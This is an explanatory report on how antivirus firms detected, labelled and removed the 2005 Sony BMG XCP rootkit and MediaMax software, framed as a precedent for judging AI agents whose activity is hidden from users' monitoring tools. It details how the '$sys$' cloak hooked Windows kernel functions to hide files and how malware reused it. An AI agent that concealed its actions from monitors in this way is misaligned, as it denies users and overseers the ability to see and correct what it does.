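# Antivirus firms' response to the Sony BMG rootkit and the treatment of AI developers' software that hides its activity

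## What was the Sony BMG rootkit, and how do security firms classify programs?

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed hidden copy-protection software on customers' Windows computers. The software, Extended Copy Protection (XCP), came from a small British company, First 4 Internet. It included a rootkit, which is software that alters an operating system to hide chosen files, processes or settings from the user or other programs. This hiding function is called cloaking. The word "rootkit" comes from Unix systems, where the administrator has "root" access. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006), hackers in the mid-1990s put together kits of tools for gaining that access and planting code without leaving a trail.

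The discs put antivirus firms in a difficult position. Their products were meant to find programs that behaved like the hidden one on the discs, but that program had a lawful purpose and the discs' seller was the world's second-largest record company. Security firms, whose software detects, blocks or removes harmful programs, now face a similar problem with AI developers, some of which make AI agents. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or operating a browser. The developer does not write out those actions in advance, so users have to rely on records and monitoring tools to learn what an agent did.

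### How XCP got onto a computer

A protected CD still has to play in an ordinary CD player, which limits what a record company can do to the music itself. Most CD copy-protection schemes therefore rely on software that runs on the buyer's computer and interferes with copying, according to Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, the main technical study of the discs. (DRM, or digital rights management, is technology that limits what a buyer can do with digital content.) XCP reached the computer through autorun. Unless the user had changed the setting, Windows at that time checked every inserted disc for a file named autorun.inf and carried out the commands in it. Holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc prevented this.

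Autorun started an installer, which displayed a licence agreement while it checked running programs against a blacklist of nearly 200 copying programs. If it found one, it gave the user 30 seconds to close it before ejecting the disc. The installer also ejected the disc if the user declined the licence. If the user accepted, it installed the whole package, which *XCP DRM Software*, an analysis by the Finnish antivirus firm F-Secure, lists as two services (background programs that start with Windows) and five drivers (low-level components that usually connect Windows to hardware).

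Windows normally showed a warning before installing drivers that Microsoft had not tested, but the XCP installer loaded its drivers by a route that Windows did not check. Mark Russinovich, the Windows specialist who found the rootkit on his own PC and first made it public, worked this out in *Inside Sony's Rootkit* (2005).

Several of the drivers enforced the copy protection. They sat between the CD drive and other programs, and when a program such as iTunes tried to read a protected disc, they replaced the music with noise. The player on the disc could bypass them and let the user burn up to three copies. A file on the hard disk stored the number of copies remaining. Anyone who found that file could try to reset the number to three, and anyone who found the drivers could try to delete them, so First 4 Internet added a driver called aries.sys to hide the file and the other drivers.

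### The "$sys$" filter

When a program such as Windows Explorer needs the contents of a folder, it calls a function in the kernel, the core of Windows. Windows looks up the function's address in a table. Aries overwrote some addresses in that table with those of its own functions, so the call went to Aries first.

Aries then checked the name of the calling program. If the name began with "$sys$", Aries returned the unaltered result, because XCP's components had to find one another. For every other program, it ran the original Windows function, removed each entry whose name began with "$sys$", and returned the shortened list. Russinovich found that Aries replaced five functions in this way, covering files, running processes and the registry (the database of Windows settings). One of the five replacements did nothing, which he took to be an oversight.

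Mika Stahlberg, a research manager at F-Secure, demonstrated the effect to MIT Technology Review with the Windows calculator. He inserted a protected CD, accepted the licence and started the calculator. Task Manager, the Windows tool that lists running programs, showed it as "calc.exe". He closed the calculator, renamed its file "$sys$calc.exe" and started it again. The calculator ran, but Task Manager no longer listed it.

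The calculator had nothing to do with music or Sony BMG. Aries checked only the first five characters of a name, not who had made the file or how it had reached the computer, so a virus writer could hide a file by starting its name with the same five characters. Halderman and Felten point out that attackers needed administrator rights to install their own rootkit, whereas on a PC with XCP even a program without those rights could hide from the administrator. Stinx-E, a malicious program that used the cloak, appeared less than two weeks after Russinovich published. Players of the online game World of Warcraft had also used the cloak to hide cheating software from the game's anti-cheat system.

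Russinovich thought the press had exaggerated this danger, since virus writers could just as easily bring their own rootkits. He may well have been right about most home machines, where XCP could only have installed itself if the user had extensive rights. He worried more about ordinary bugs, because an administrator cannot patch or remove a program that nobody can see, so any flaw in it would be permanent.

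 Stinx-E, at any rate, did not spread far.

### Contact with Sony BMG, and the trouble with removal

Each time someone played an XCP disc on a PC with an internet connection, the disc's player software sent a Sony web server a code that identified the album. The server could log that code with the time and the computer's IP address. Russinovich confirmed this with a free network-tracing tool and described it in a follow-up post, now in Microsoft's archive as *More on Sony* (2005). The player was apparently checking for new artwork and lyrics. He doubted that Sony did anything with the data, but the licence didn't mention these connections.

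First 4 Internet replied in the comments that the player only fetched a banner and never sent back information about the consumer. That is hard to reconcile with the trace, in which the request included the album's code. An outside audit later found that nobody was using the function to monitor listening habits. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, still considered the failure to disclose the function deceptive in its *Complaint* (2007), because buyers would have wanted to know about it.

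This contact was undisclosed behaviour, because Sony BMG did not tell users about it, though an ordinary tool could reveal it. The files hidden by Aries were a case of concealed behaviour, because XCP actively hid them from ordinary tools. Concealed behaviour is the harder problem for a security firm, because it interferes with the lists its scanner may depend on.

Removing XCP was difficult even for people who had found it. The CDs carried no uninstaller, and the software did not appear in the Windows list of removable programs. Sony BMG at first made customers fill out a web form, wait for an email, fill out another form and wait again. The uninstaller they received left behind a component that let any website run code on the computer. Sony BMG had a safe replacement on its site by early December 2005.

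Users who skipped all this and deleted the hidden files lost the use of their CD drives. Windows keeps a record of the filter drivers attached to each device and does not start the device if one of those drivers' files is missing. Russinovich described the repair in his original post, which Hettinga forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit* (2005). He found the leftover entries in the registry, but even an administrator could not delete them, so he used a special tool to get the necessary rights. John Guarino, a Manhattan computer consultant who had run into the same files on his customers' machines, usually gave up and reinstalled Windows.

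Antivirus products could do the same damage, so a firm that deleted everything it found could leave its customer worse off. The Arizona Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance or Discontinuance* (2018), a posted copy of Sony BMG's settlement with 39 states and the District of Columbia, records that some third-party security programs tried to remove XCP and in certain instances disabled the drive.

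XCP was on 52 titles. When Sony BMG recalled the discs in November 2005, the Associated Press reported that 4.7 million had been made and 2.1 million sold. The states later gave higher figures of about 5 million shipped to shops and 3 million bought. Nobody knows how many of those discs went into a Windows PC, but the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found traces linking the rootkit to hundreds of thousands of systems, possibly millions, in 131 countries.

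### MediaMax

Sony BMG also used a second copy-protection program, MediaMax, from the Arizona company SunnComm. Version 5 was on 27 titles and 6.9 million discs by the states' count, and an older version was on 10.3 million more. MediaMax had no rootkit, but it installed software without users' consent.

In Princeton CITP's *Sony Shipping Spyware from SunnComm, Too*, J. Alex Halderman, then at Princeton, described how SunnComm's software was installed. Autorun launched the installer, which copied around a dozen files, totalling more than 12 megabytes, to the hard disk before displaying a licence. One of the files was a driver that blocked copying, and the installer started it at once. If the user then declined the licence, the files stayed on the disk and the driver kept running until the computer restarted. Sony BMG stated in the licence that the software would be installed after the user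 agreed.

Halderman at first believed that the driver would stay off after a restart unless the user had accepted the licence. A reader corrected him, and he retested. In Princeton CITP's *MediaMax Permanently Installs and Runs Unwanted Software, Even If User Declines EULA* (2005), he reported that if a user refused the end-user licence agreement (EULA), restarted and later inserted another version 5 disc, the driver could be set to run every time Windows started, even if the user refused again. His earlier tests had missed this because each began from a fresh copy of Windows. He and Felten could not tell whether SunnComm had planned the permanent activation or had failed to test for it, but they had no doubt that the company chose to install software before users consented.

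Anyone who knew the name of MediaMax's driver could find it with one Windows command. XCP installed only after the user clicked "Agree", but then hid itself. A security firm that checked only for cloaking would have passed MediaMax, and one that checked only for that click would have passed XCP.

### From a sample to a verdict

To classify a program, a security firm first needs a sample, or at least a trace of one. F-Secure's came from Guarino, who had detected the files with its software and emailed the firm his logs. Much of this collection is now automatic. Microsoft, whose antivirus program Defender comes with Windows, checks the reputation of programs as people download them and invites users to submit suspicious files. According to Microsoft's *Developer FAQ*, the company may ask participants in its protection service for copies of a program.

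Security firms then analyze the program. F-Secure's researchers, for example, ordered one of the CDs, installed it on a quarantined PC and ran BlackLight, their rootkit detector. BlackLight found more files than Windows Explorer showed, which is a reliable sign that something is filtering the list. The researchers could then work out which driver was hiding the files and what else it might hide.

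Security firms have to turn their analysis into something that a product can apply on millions of machines, such as a signature, a pattern by which security software recognises a program already analysed. Signatures are precise, but they cannot help against a program that no analyst has examined, and Guarino's antivirus software had not identified XCP as a threat. Cloaking makes detection harder still, because a scanner that gets its list of files from Windows never receives the hidden ones. F-Secure warned in its weblog that even an up-to-date product might miss a virus hidden by XCP.

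The alternative is behavioural detection, which identifies programs by what they do rather than by a stored pattern of their code. A rule against drivers that rewrite the kernel's table to hide files could have caught XCP on the first day, but it might also have caught reputable products. Russinovich noted that Symantec's Norton software used rootkit techniques to hide backup copies of deleted files, so that users would not erase them by accident, and that Kaspersky's antivirus hid its own scanning data. He thought these cases were very different from Sony's, because the hiding was meant to help the customer and the software was easy to uninstall, but he still advised against hiding files or data. A behavioural rule can detect that a program hides files, but deciding whether the hiding is acceptable requires a separate judgement. In practice, firms mix methods. Microsoft, for example, combines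 machine learning, behavioural detection and more general rules, and usually has a verdict on a suspicious file in a fraction of a second.

Security firms label harmful software, such as viruses and spyware, as malware. A potentially unwanted application (PUA), which some firms call a potentially unwanted program (PUP), is software that a firm does not class as malware but that many users would refuse if they knew what it did. Microsoft's *Protect your PC from unwanted software* gives as examples programs that show unwanted advertising or secretly use a computer to generate cryptocurrency, so a program can act in secret without being classed as malware. Microsoft publishes the criteria that guide its analysts and automated systems.

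The security community did not agree on how to classify XCP. F-Secure concluded that it was not a virus, since it did not copy itself and had no malicious features, but that it could still count as malware because it hid from the user and offered no way to uninstall it. *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) notes that some in the security community called it a rootkit and others a potentially unwanted program. Tom's Hardware's *Sony BMG copy protection may be stealthy, but is it a "rootkit?"* argued that a true rootkit also opens a line of communication to a remote computer, which XCP apparently did not. This definition is narrower than the one Russinovich, Halderman and Felten used, but the difference matters little to the PC's owner, because files are hidden either way.

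The label affects whether the product warns the user, blocks the program from running, or removes it. Microsoft's antivirus program tries to block malware before it can infect a device, while for a PUA Windows can show a warning and leave the decision to the user. With XCP, a firm could also disable Aries and leave the copy protection running. That exposed the hidden files and kept the CD drive working, but the customer still had software with no proper uninstaller.

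### False positives

A false positive is an alarm about a harmless file, usually raised because the file's code or behaviour resembles that of a harmful program. The mistake can do serious harm when the antivirus product acts on it automatically. In the spring of 2026, a faulty update led Microsoft Defender to flag legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware. Computers use these certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware*, reports that Defender removed some of them from Windows systems before Microsoft issued a fix.

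False alarms also count against firms in test results. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* includes a check for false alarms on the ground that they can disrupt work as much as malware does. AV-Comparatives, another independent laboratory, adjusted the awards of products that raised too many false alarms in its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026). Its *False Alarm Test* (2026) explains that any firm can score well against malware if its rules are loose enough, and that a loose rule that misfires on a rare file today may misfire on a common one later.

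Antivirus firms also usually hear about programs they wrongly removed sooner than about ones they failed to flag. A customer whose working program disappears will complain the same day, whereas XCP went unnoticed for at least six months. Caution about flagging a large company's software is therefore not in itself evidence of favouritism.

An alarm about XCP could have been accurate or a false positive, depending on its wording. F-Secure predicted that XCP would set off "false alarms" in every antivirus product that looked for rootkits, but allowed on the same page that XCP could count as malware. It would have been wrong to tell users that their computer had a virus, but accurate to tell them that a copy-protection program from a Sony BMG disc was hiding files and that other programs could hide the same way. AV-Comparatives similarly suggests that today's products explain their detections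 instead of classing everything as malware.

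## What did each security firm do, and when?

Volunteers came across XCP months before any antivirus firm did. Eric Howes, a regular on anti-spyware forums, recalled in eWeek's *Security Vendors Clueless Over Rootkit Invasion* that people had stumbled on the rootkit "months and months ago" without being able to trace it to Sony BMG. Even Russinovich, who had helped write a rootkit detector, needed seven custom-made tools to work out whose software it was.

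On 30 September 2005, John Guarino found the files on his own PC and traced them to a new Sony BMG album he remembered playing on it the day before. He decided that he could not take on a record company, sent F-Secure his logs and took no further action.

### F-Secure's private warning

F-Secure bought two of the CDs from Amazon on 3 October. Its researchers at first hesitated to call the software a security threat because its purpose was obviously copy protection. "DRM as such is not bad," the firm's director of research, Santeri Kangas, told MIT Technology Review. The researchers changed their minds when they saw that the cloaking could hide other things too.

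F-Secure then told Sony BMG but said nothing in public. On 2 November, after readers had accused the firm of stealing Russinovich's work, its chief research officer, Mikko Hyppönen (2005), posted the September log and the Amazon receipt in *Please stop flaming us*. He wrote that the firm had stayed quiet because it worried about teaching virus writers the "$sys$" trick.

The sources disagree about when Sony BMG received the warning. Mulligan and Perzanowski, citing BusinessWeek, date it to 4 October, while MIT Technology Review gives 17 October. Hyppönen told IEEE Spectrum it was 7 October (*Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*). Russinovich, in *Premature Victory Declaration?*, put the contact a month before his own post, which fits the earlier dates. Sony BMG had about two to four weeks before the story broke, depending on which date is right.

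An anonymous Sony BMG insider told IEEE Spectrum that F-Secure got in touch in early October but raised security issues only in the middle of the month. Thomas Hesse, who ran Sony BMG's digital business, likewise told BusinessWeek that the first alert had looked like a "routine matter". F-Secure had ordered its CDs only on 3 October, so on the 4th it can hardly have known much more than what was in Guarino's logs. The dates could therefore be reconciled if F-Secure made first contact on the 4th and gave a full warning on the 17th. However, Hyppönen said that on 7 October he had already presented the danger of hidden malware, and the insider had an obvious interest in the later date.

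F-Secure first approached an Austrian Sony subsidiary that manufactures CDs. When it reached Sony BMG's Los Angeles office, managers there were angry that it had discussed their software with a competing unit of Sony. They then asked it to work with First 4 Internet. Kangas thought the only solution was to stop shipping this version of XCP. First 4 Internet wanted to release a version without the rootkit in 2006 and give an uninstaller to customers who asked for one. This would have left the millions of discs already sold unchanged. F-Secure had a public report ready but held it back until the uninstaller existed, as was customary in the security business.

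Sony BMG later said it had acted as fast as it could and had expected to disclose the problem and offer a patch at the same time, according to a BusinessWeek passage quoted in Slashdot's *Sony Warned Weeks Ahead of Rootkit Flap*. BusinessWeek also reported that the company had wanted to keep the problem quiet, which does not necessarily contradict Sony BMG's account.

Other researchers knew as well. On 1 November, a few hours after F-Secure published, Nick FitzGerald wrote to the security mailing list funsec that "some of us" had heard about the rootkit "a week or so back" but were "honour bound" not to go public for a while (FitzGerald 2005, *Sony, Rootkits and Digital Rights Management Gone Too Far*). He did not say who had told them, or whether any of them worked for other antivirus firms. If any did, those firms had about a week's head start that they could not openly use.

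### The first ten days

Russinovich published his analysis on 31 October, and F-Secure published its own the next morning. Hyppönen's *The "Sony rootkit" case* (2005) called the program a rootkit but added that DRM software is "not malicious" and has other reasons for hiding. F-Secure's BlackLight scanner could already detect the program, but Hyppönen advised customers not to remove it with F-Secure's products, because they might lose their CD drive, and sent them to Sony BMG's web form instead. He also warned that Sony BMG's removal process would install further components.

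The security writer Bruce Schneier later praised F-Secure as the first and loudest critic of Sony BMG, in *Sony's DRM Rootkit* (2005). Yet F-Secure's advice still relied on Sony BMG to remove the software. On 16 November, in *News from the Lab* (2005), F-Secure advised users with an active rootkit to get the update that removed the cloaking, then wait for Sony BMG to repair its uninstaller before removing the rest.

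Computer Associates, an American software company with a security division, went further. Borland (2005), in *Antivirus firms target Sony 'rootkit'*, reported that on Monday 7 November the company said it had found more problems and was releasing a tool to uninstall the software directly. It objected that the Sony BMG player made itself the computer's default player and reported which CDs people played, and that the software seemed to add noise to copies made from unprotected CDs. Sam Curry, a vice president, also complained about the lack of notice, consent and an easy removal tool. These objections gave the company reason to remove more than Aries, the driver that did the hiding.

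Computer Associates called the rootkit a trojan and the music player spyware, according to the web developer Chris Shiflett's post *Computer Associates Steps Up* (2005). This helps explain why the company's labels look inconsistent in the press. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony aims at pirates* reports the label as a Trojan "pest", meaning software with a hidden intent, while Russinovich reported "spyware".

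It is less clear when customers got the promised removal. A forum post of 13 November, Smokey's *PestPatrol will detect and remove Sony's rootkit-enabled DRM software* (2005), relayed word from Curry that the company's anti-spyware program would add four Sony "pests" to its detections in an update due that week. The announcement came before any known malware used the cloak, but this part of the update probably came after.

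McAfee added detection on 9 November, by Schneier's account, and as of 15 November it removed only the cloaking. Its website said that McAfee "detects, removes and prevents reinstallation of XCP", but added that the copy protection would continue to work. It also warned that uninstalling XCP might have caused system crashes.

Symantec said on the same day, 9 November, that its antivirus software would identify the program but not remove it. It would send users to Sony BMG's site for the patch that exposed the hidden files, or for uninstall instructions. Vincent Weafer, a senior director, told Borland that this was not a virus or malicious code but "technology that could be misused", and that Symantec was trying to work cooperatively. Consistent with that description, Symantec labelled the program SecurityRisk.First4DRM. On 11 November it issued a tool that removed the cloaking. Symantec's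 description of the tool, as Schneier quoted it on 17 November, still called the hidden program "a legitimate application".

### Malware under the cloak

Stinx-E, the first malicious program to use the cloak, appeared on 9 or 10 November. *AV Firms Say New Trojan Uses Sony DRM Rootkit* (eWeek, 2005) dates its discovery to Wednesday the 9th, while *'Bots' for Sony CD software spotted online* (Borland, 2005) dates it to early Thursday the 10th. Bitdefender claims in *First Trojan Using Sony DRM Detected* (2005) that it spotted the program first, at 12.15 GMT, but does not give the day. Kaspersky and F-Secure announced Stinx-E on the 10th.

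Each firm also had its own name for the malware. Sophos called it Stinx-E, Kaspersky called it Breplibot.b, Bitdefender called it Snyd.A and Symantec called it Ryknos, so reports from that week can seem to describe several separate attacks. The malware did have some variants, and United Press International's *Security firms react to rootkit* (2005) counted four of them by mid-November.

The program arrived by email, mostly at business addresses, disguised as a photograph from a British business magazine. Opening the attachment installed a bot, a program that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. The bot copied itself into the Windows system folder as "$sys$drv.exe" so that Aries would hide it.

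F-Secure's *Breplibot Stinx* (2005) reports tests of three variants of the bot in four situations. On a clean PC the bot worked, but any up-to-date antivirus product could detect it. It was equally visible on a PC where the user had installed Sony BMG's patch. The bot failed to install on a PC with the cloaking active, which was the only situation where its disguise could have helped a new infection. It ended up hidden only if it had infected the PC before the user played an XCP disc.

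Borland reported on 10 November that later variants had overcome the early flaws and could take over a computer while hidden by the cloak. F-Secure's tests a day later, which included two of the later variants, contradict this. F-Secure's account is more convincing because it specified what it tested and had no reason to play down a danger it had predicted. The cloak probably hid very few bots in those first days. Curry nonetheless said that the vulnerability was no longer theoretical, and the bot's existence may have mattered more than its effectiveness to a firm deciding how to word an alert.

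### Sophos, Bitdefender, Kaspersky and Microsoft

Sophos, a British firm, announced its tool on 10 November, after the bot had appeared. Its spokesman, Graham Cluley, described the cloaking as a vulnerability that customers could now check for and remove. The Register's *Sophos develops Sony DRM unmasking tool* (2005) reported that the tool stopped the cloaking and kept it from reinstalling, but left Sony BMG's other components in place because deleting them might make the system unstable. First 4 Internet had advised Sophos on the tool. eWeek understood Cluley to mean that users could also disable the media player, so the two reports differ on what the tool could disable.

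Bitdefender, part of a Romanian company, said it had already upgraded its software to recognise any program that tried to hide behind Sony BMG's XCP component. It was still preparing a tool to detect XCP itself. Kaspersky's *New backdoor program uses Sony rootkit* (2005) announces detection of the bot that used the rootkit, but does not mention flagging or removing the rootkit itself.

Microsoft was the last of the large firms to act. It announced that its anti-spyware program would detect and remove the rootkit component, after what BetaNews' *Microsoft to Detect, Remove Sony DRM* (2005) called "earlier indecision". Schneier dates the announcement to 13 November, but Naraine's *Microsoft to Zap Sony DRM Rootkit* (2005) reported it on the 12th, a day after Sony BMG said it would suspend production of XCP discs. Jason Garms wrote in *Sony DRM Rootkit* that Microsoft used "a set of objective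 criteria". He did not say which of them XCP had met, but he did mention that rootkits harm security, reliability and performance.

Microsoft released the signature on 17 November and named it WinNT/F4IRootkit, after First 4 Internet. Allred and Mador (2005), in *Sony rootkit signatures now available*, stressed that Microsoft was "not removing or disabling Sony's XCP software", only the rootkit inside it. In December Microsoft added the signature to its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free cleaner for Windows. CDRinfo's *Microsoft's Tool Removes Sony BMG's Rootkit* (2005) gives Microsoft's severity rating as "moderate", but wrongly says the tool removes the copy protection.

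That mistake was common. For example, United Press International wrote that Symantec and F-Secure could now "safely eliminate" XCP. Russinovich complained about such reports in mid-November, because the antivirus cleaners he had examined removed only Aries. He also disputed the word "safely", because the cleaners, like Sony BMG's own patch, unloaded Aries while Windows was running. Windows might pause a program just after it called one of the functions that Aries replaced, to let another program run. If the cleaner unloaded Aries during that pause, the first program would resume at a memory address where the driver's code no longer existed, and Windows would crash.

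Several firms removed the cloaking in a way that could crash the system. The risk was small, and a tool could avoid it by deleting the entry that told Windows to load Aries and asking the user to restart. The same firms had said they left the copy protection in place partly because removing it could damage the system.

The table gives the firms' responses in order, with the arrival of the bot and Sony BMG's suspension for comparison.

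| Date in November 2005 | Firm or event | Label or description | What the firm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F-Secure | Rootkit; DRM software "not malicious" | Nothing at first; sent users to Sony BMG |
| 7 | Computer Associates | Trojan for the rootkit, spyware for the player | Cloaking and copy protection, by its own announcement |
| 9 | McAfee | XCP | Cloaking only |
| 9 | Symantec | "Security risk" | Nothing at first; cloaking only from the 11th |
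| 9 or 10 | *First bot to use the cloak* | | |
| 9 or 10 | Bitdefender | "Sony DRM component" | Nothing yet; detection tool in preparation |
| 10 | Kaspersky | Label for the bot only | The announcement covers only the bot |
| 10 | Sophos | Vulnerability | Cloaking; reports differ on the player |
| 11 | *Sony BMG suspends production of XCP discs* | | |
| 12 | Microsoft | WinNT/F4IRootkit | Cloaking only, from the 17th |

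### Were the firms waiting for malware?

Russinovich guessed that most firms had held back until a real threat could "shield them from a potential problem with Sony". He made an exception for F-Secure and Computer Associates, which had spoken up earlier.

The dates only partly support him. McAfee's detection and Symantec's first announcement both came on 9 November, either the day the bot was discovered or the day before. Borland's article about Symantec that day still described malware hidden by the cloak as only a possibility. Firms also need time to write and test a detection, so both were probably working on theirs before they heard of the bot. A week of headlines and a lawsuit may have been enough to make them act.

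His guess fits the later steps better. Sophos acted after the bot appeared and cited the danger from virus writers. Symantec released its removal tool on 11 November, and Softpedia's *Backdoor.Ryknos Removal Tool* lists both the bot and the Sony BMG component as targets. Microsoft's announcement also followed the bot, but by then Sony BMG had suspended production, and a firm that flagged the rootkit was at much less risk of a quarrel. The dates alone don't establish which of the two events led Microsoft to act.

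### MediaMax

It is unclear whether any security firm flagged MediaMax, Sony BMG's other copy-protection program. F-Secure's weblog for November 2005 and Microsoft's two announcements cover only XCP. Computer Associates' four Sony "pests" might include MediaMax, but accounts of the firm's labels describe the rootkit and the player that came with it.

The firms had reason to examine MediaMax, which Halderman called spyware on Princeton CITP's weblog on 11 November. The program also had a serious security hole, which Mulligan and Perzanowski describe. It let every user of a computer, including guests with no administrator rights, change the files in its folder. An intruder could replace one of those files with malicious code, which would run the next time an administrator inserted a MediaMax disc. The hole could allow more damage than a hidden file and was present on many more discs, but it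 involved no cloaking.

### What Kaminsky counted

Dan Kaminsky counted more than half a million name servers, a number that many accounts of the episode wrongly give as the number of computers the rootkit infected. Name servers translate internet names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses. They keep recent answers in a cache for a while to avoid looking them up again.

XCP's player had to look up the address of Sony BMG's server before contacting it, which left a record in the cache of the PC's name server. Kaminsky already had a list of about three million name servers from earlier research. He used a technique called cache snooping, asking each server whether certain addresses were in its cache, with a query that stops the server from looking them up elsewhere. About 950,000 servers tested positive, and he discarded some 350,000 of these as false positives, according to Tom's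 Hardware's *Sony malware infections in the millions*. In *Welcome To Planet Sony*, Kaminsky (2005) counted 568,200 name servers and wrote that only Sony and First 4 Internet knew how many computers that represented.

The number of computers could be much higher, because one name server may answer for a whole company or internet provider. It could also be lower, because, as Shostack + Friends' *568,200 DNS servers Know Sony* (2005) points out, a laptop carried between networks leaves a trace in each. A reader of Schneier's weblog added that one of the addresses also hosted ordinary web pages, which curious people may have visited during the scandal. Another of the three addresses, license.suncom2.com, seems from its name to belong to SunnComm, so some of the traces may have come from MediaMax.

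Norton (2005), in *Sony Numbers Add Up to Trouble*, wrote of half a million "networks", which is more accurate. eWeek's headline, *Sony's Rootkit Is on 500,000 Systems, Expert Says*, wrongly presented the figure as a count of infected systems. Schneier made the same mistake, although two days earlier, in *Still More on Sony's DRM Rootkit*, he had quoted a warning that the figure was not a tally of infections and said that the data didn't "smell right" to him.

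Microsoft's removal tool gives a firmer number, because it counted the computers it cleaned. By March 2006 it had removed malicious software from 5.7 million computers. About 14 percent of these had a rootkit, or 9 percent if Sony BMG's is excluded. In *Sony rookit on 1/4 million PCs*, a Microsoft employee calculated from the difference that the tool had removed XCP's rootkit from roughly 250,000 computers. The calculation misses any PC that also had another rootkit, since it would still be among the 9 percent. It also leaves out everyone who had already removed the cloaking by other means or never ran the tool, so the real total must have been higher.

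## Why were most security firms slow?

Most security firms did not find XCP in the months before Mark Russinovich's post of 31 October 2005, and they took more than a week to detect it after he published. These two failures need separate explanations. A firm that did not know about XCP could not have been favouring its maker, so favouritism cannot explain the first failure. Ignorance cannot explain the second, because newspapers were already covering the program.

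### Schneier's charge

In a Wired column posted on 17 November, Schneier said the real story was the "collusion" between big media companies and the security firms that computer owners pay for protection, rather than the lawsuits, the recall or Sony BMG's clumsy public statements. He said the big security firms' failure to notice the rootkit or do anything about it showed "incompetence at best, and lousy ethics at worst".

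Schneier compared the response to XCP with how security firms usually treat new malware, which they race each other to detect and remove. XCP hid itself, altered Windows, contacted a server and damaged the computer of anyone who tried to delete it. He argued that no firm would have hesitated if such a program had come from a criminal gang, yet Symantec was still calling the hidden software legitimate in mid-November. Schneier thought the only thing that made it legitimate was that a multinational corporation had put it there. He also suggested a motive for Microsoft, which was building copy protection into the next version of Windows and wanted media companies to sell their products through it. He offered no such motive for Symantec or McAfee.

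"Collusion" could mean that a firm knew what XCP did and agreed with its maker to leave it alone, or only that firms gave a well-known company the benefit of the doubt without any agreement. Schneier's evidence, the delay and the half-hearted removal, fits both meanings. He also overstated the delay when he said the firms had "over a year's lead time". According to Borland, the first commercial XCP disc in the United States came out nearly eight months before 9 November 2005.

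Giving companies the benefit of the doubt was ordinary practice. Writing about a later program, the security blogger Didier Stevens (2007) expected antivirus firms to treat rootkit-like software from a company differently from a criminal's, because customers are more likely to object when it is removed and because removing it may break the system. Both reasons applied to XCP. Customers needed its player to hear the disc on a PC, and deleting its drivers disabled the CD drive. These are good reasons to remove a program carefully, but they don't explain why a firm would keep quiet about it.

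Antivirus firms had hesitated in the same way over spyware. According to The Irish Times' *Anti-virus companies slow to tackle Sony's spy software*, modern spyware began with a program called Gator in 1998, and antivirus companies did not deal with it until 2003. The companies behind spyware claimed a legal right to have it on people's computers. They were Silicon Valley start-ups, much smaller than Sony BMG, so fear of a large company is unlikely to explain the delay. Antivirus firms seem to have held back simply because the makers were lawful businesses with an argument about consent.

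### What did Symantec know?

The best evidence for an actual agreement came from First 4 Internet. In an early news story by John Borland, which Ed Felten quoted on Princeton CITP's weblog, the company said that the cloaking was not a risk and that its team had "worked closely with big antivirus companies such as Symantec" to make sure of that. Taken at face value, this means Symantec knew about the cloaking and let it pass.

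Symantec's Vincent Weafer gave a different account in MIT Technology Review's *The Root of the Problem* (2005): "We had not looked at this particular technology before."

A correction to the news story removed most of the conflict. Seltzer (2005), in *Tough Decisions*, a column for eWeek, noted that the news site had changed its story to say that Symantec and First 4 Internet had worked together on First 4 Internet's digital imaging software. Symantec therefore knew the company through another product, and Weafer's statement can be true as it stands.

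The correction doesn't clear everybody, since First 4 Internet had spoken of "big antivirus companies" and Seltzer mentions no correction about the others. Weafer also had an interest in denying any earlier knowledge, and his sentence doesn't rule out that a colleague had heard of First 4 Internet's work on CDs. But First 4 Internet had at least as strong an interest in exaggerating, because it had just been caught and wanted to sound responsible. Its chief executive, Mathew Gilliat-Smith, also said in that story that the company had received no comments about malware in eight months. Felten replied that Amazon's customer reviews contained plenty of complaints about the software and that people had discussed the problems on the security forum CastleCops.

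First 4 Internet's next steps also fit Weafer's account better. In Tom's Hardware's *Sony BMG's DRM provider does not rule out future use of stealth*, Gilliat-Smith said the company had offered antivirus firms tools to get past the cloak and scan the hidden folder. In *Digging Out Sony's DRM Rootkit*, he presented a patch of this kind as a response to the attention Russinovich had attracted. Firms that had discussed the cloaking with First 4 Internet months earlier would presumably have had such a tool already. This isn't proof, because a firm could have known about the cloak and not cared to look behind it.

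Contact between a software maker and a security firm proves little. Makers regularly work with antivirus firms to prevent false alarms, and Seltzer considered this a good thing. F-Secure, the antivirus firm that Schneier praised, had the best-documented contacts with Sony BMG before 31 October.

### Before 31 October

According to Techdirt's *Anti-Virus Firm Admits Current Methods Can't Catch Things Like Sony's Rootkit*, one antivirus firm replied to Schneier that a firm can classify a problem only after somebody alerts it, and that nobody was complaining about the rootkit. Felten's examples show that people were complaining, though not necessarily to antivirus firms. Volunteers on the anti-spyware forums had seen traces of XCP but could not say where they came from. A firm can do little with a report of odd files unless it also gets a sample or learns where to find one. John Guarino had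 traced the files to a particular CD, so his email gave F-Secure that lead.

The sample mattered because XCP was easiest to catch before it installed itself. An ordinary scanner with a signature for the installer could have recognised it on the disc, but an analyst needed the disc to write that signature. Seltzer thought it unreasonable to expect antivirus firms to buy and test every version of every major commercial program for malware, let alone every music CD.

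Once the rootkit was installed, a scanner needed a way to detect what it was hiding, and most scanners had none. F-Secure was the first firm to build a rootkit detector into its security suite, and eWeek reported that Symantec, McAfee and Trend Micro had no true rootkit detection. Jamie Butler, who had written an early demonstration rootkit called FU, told eWeek that nobody had been paying attention to rootkits when he wrote it more than two years earlier.

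Products could also use heuristics, rules that judge an unfamiliar program by suspicious features. Seltzer called most of them "pretty lame" and did not know whether any had caught XCP. He also said they are hard to get right, because a program like Windows' FORMAT.EXE can wipe a hard disk and yet isn't malware. Schneier thought XCP's contact with Sony BMG's server should have exposed it. But a music player that asks its publisher's server for new artwork looks much like any other music player, and few people would have been suspicious of one from Sony. Russinovich told MIT Technology Review that most users would have let the software install even if Windows had warned them about the driver.

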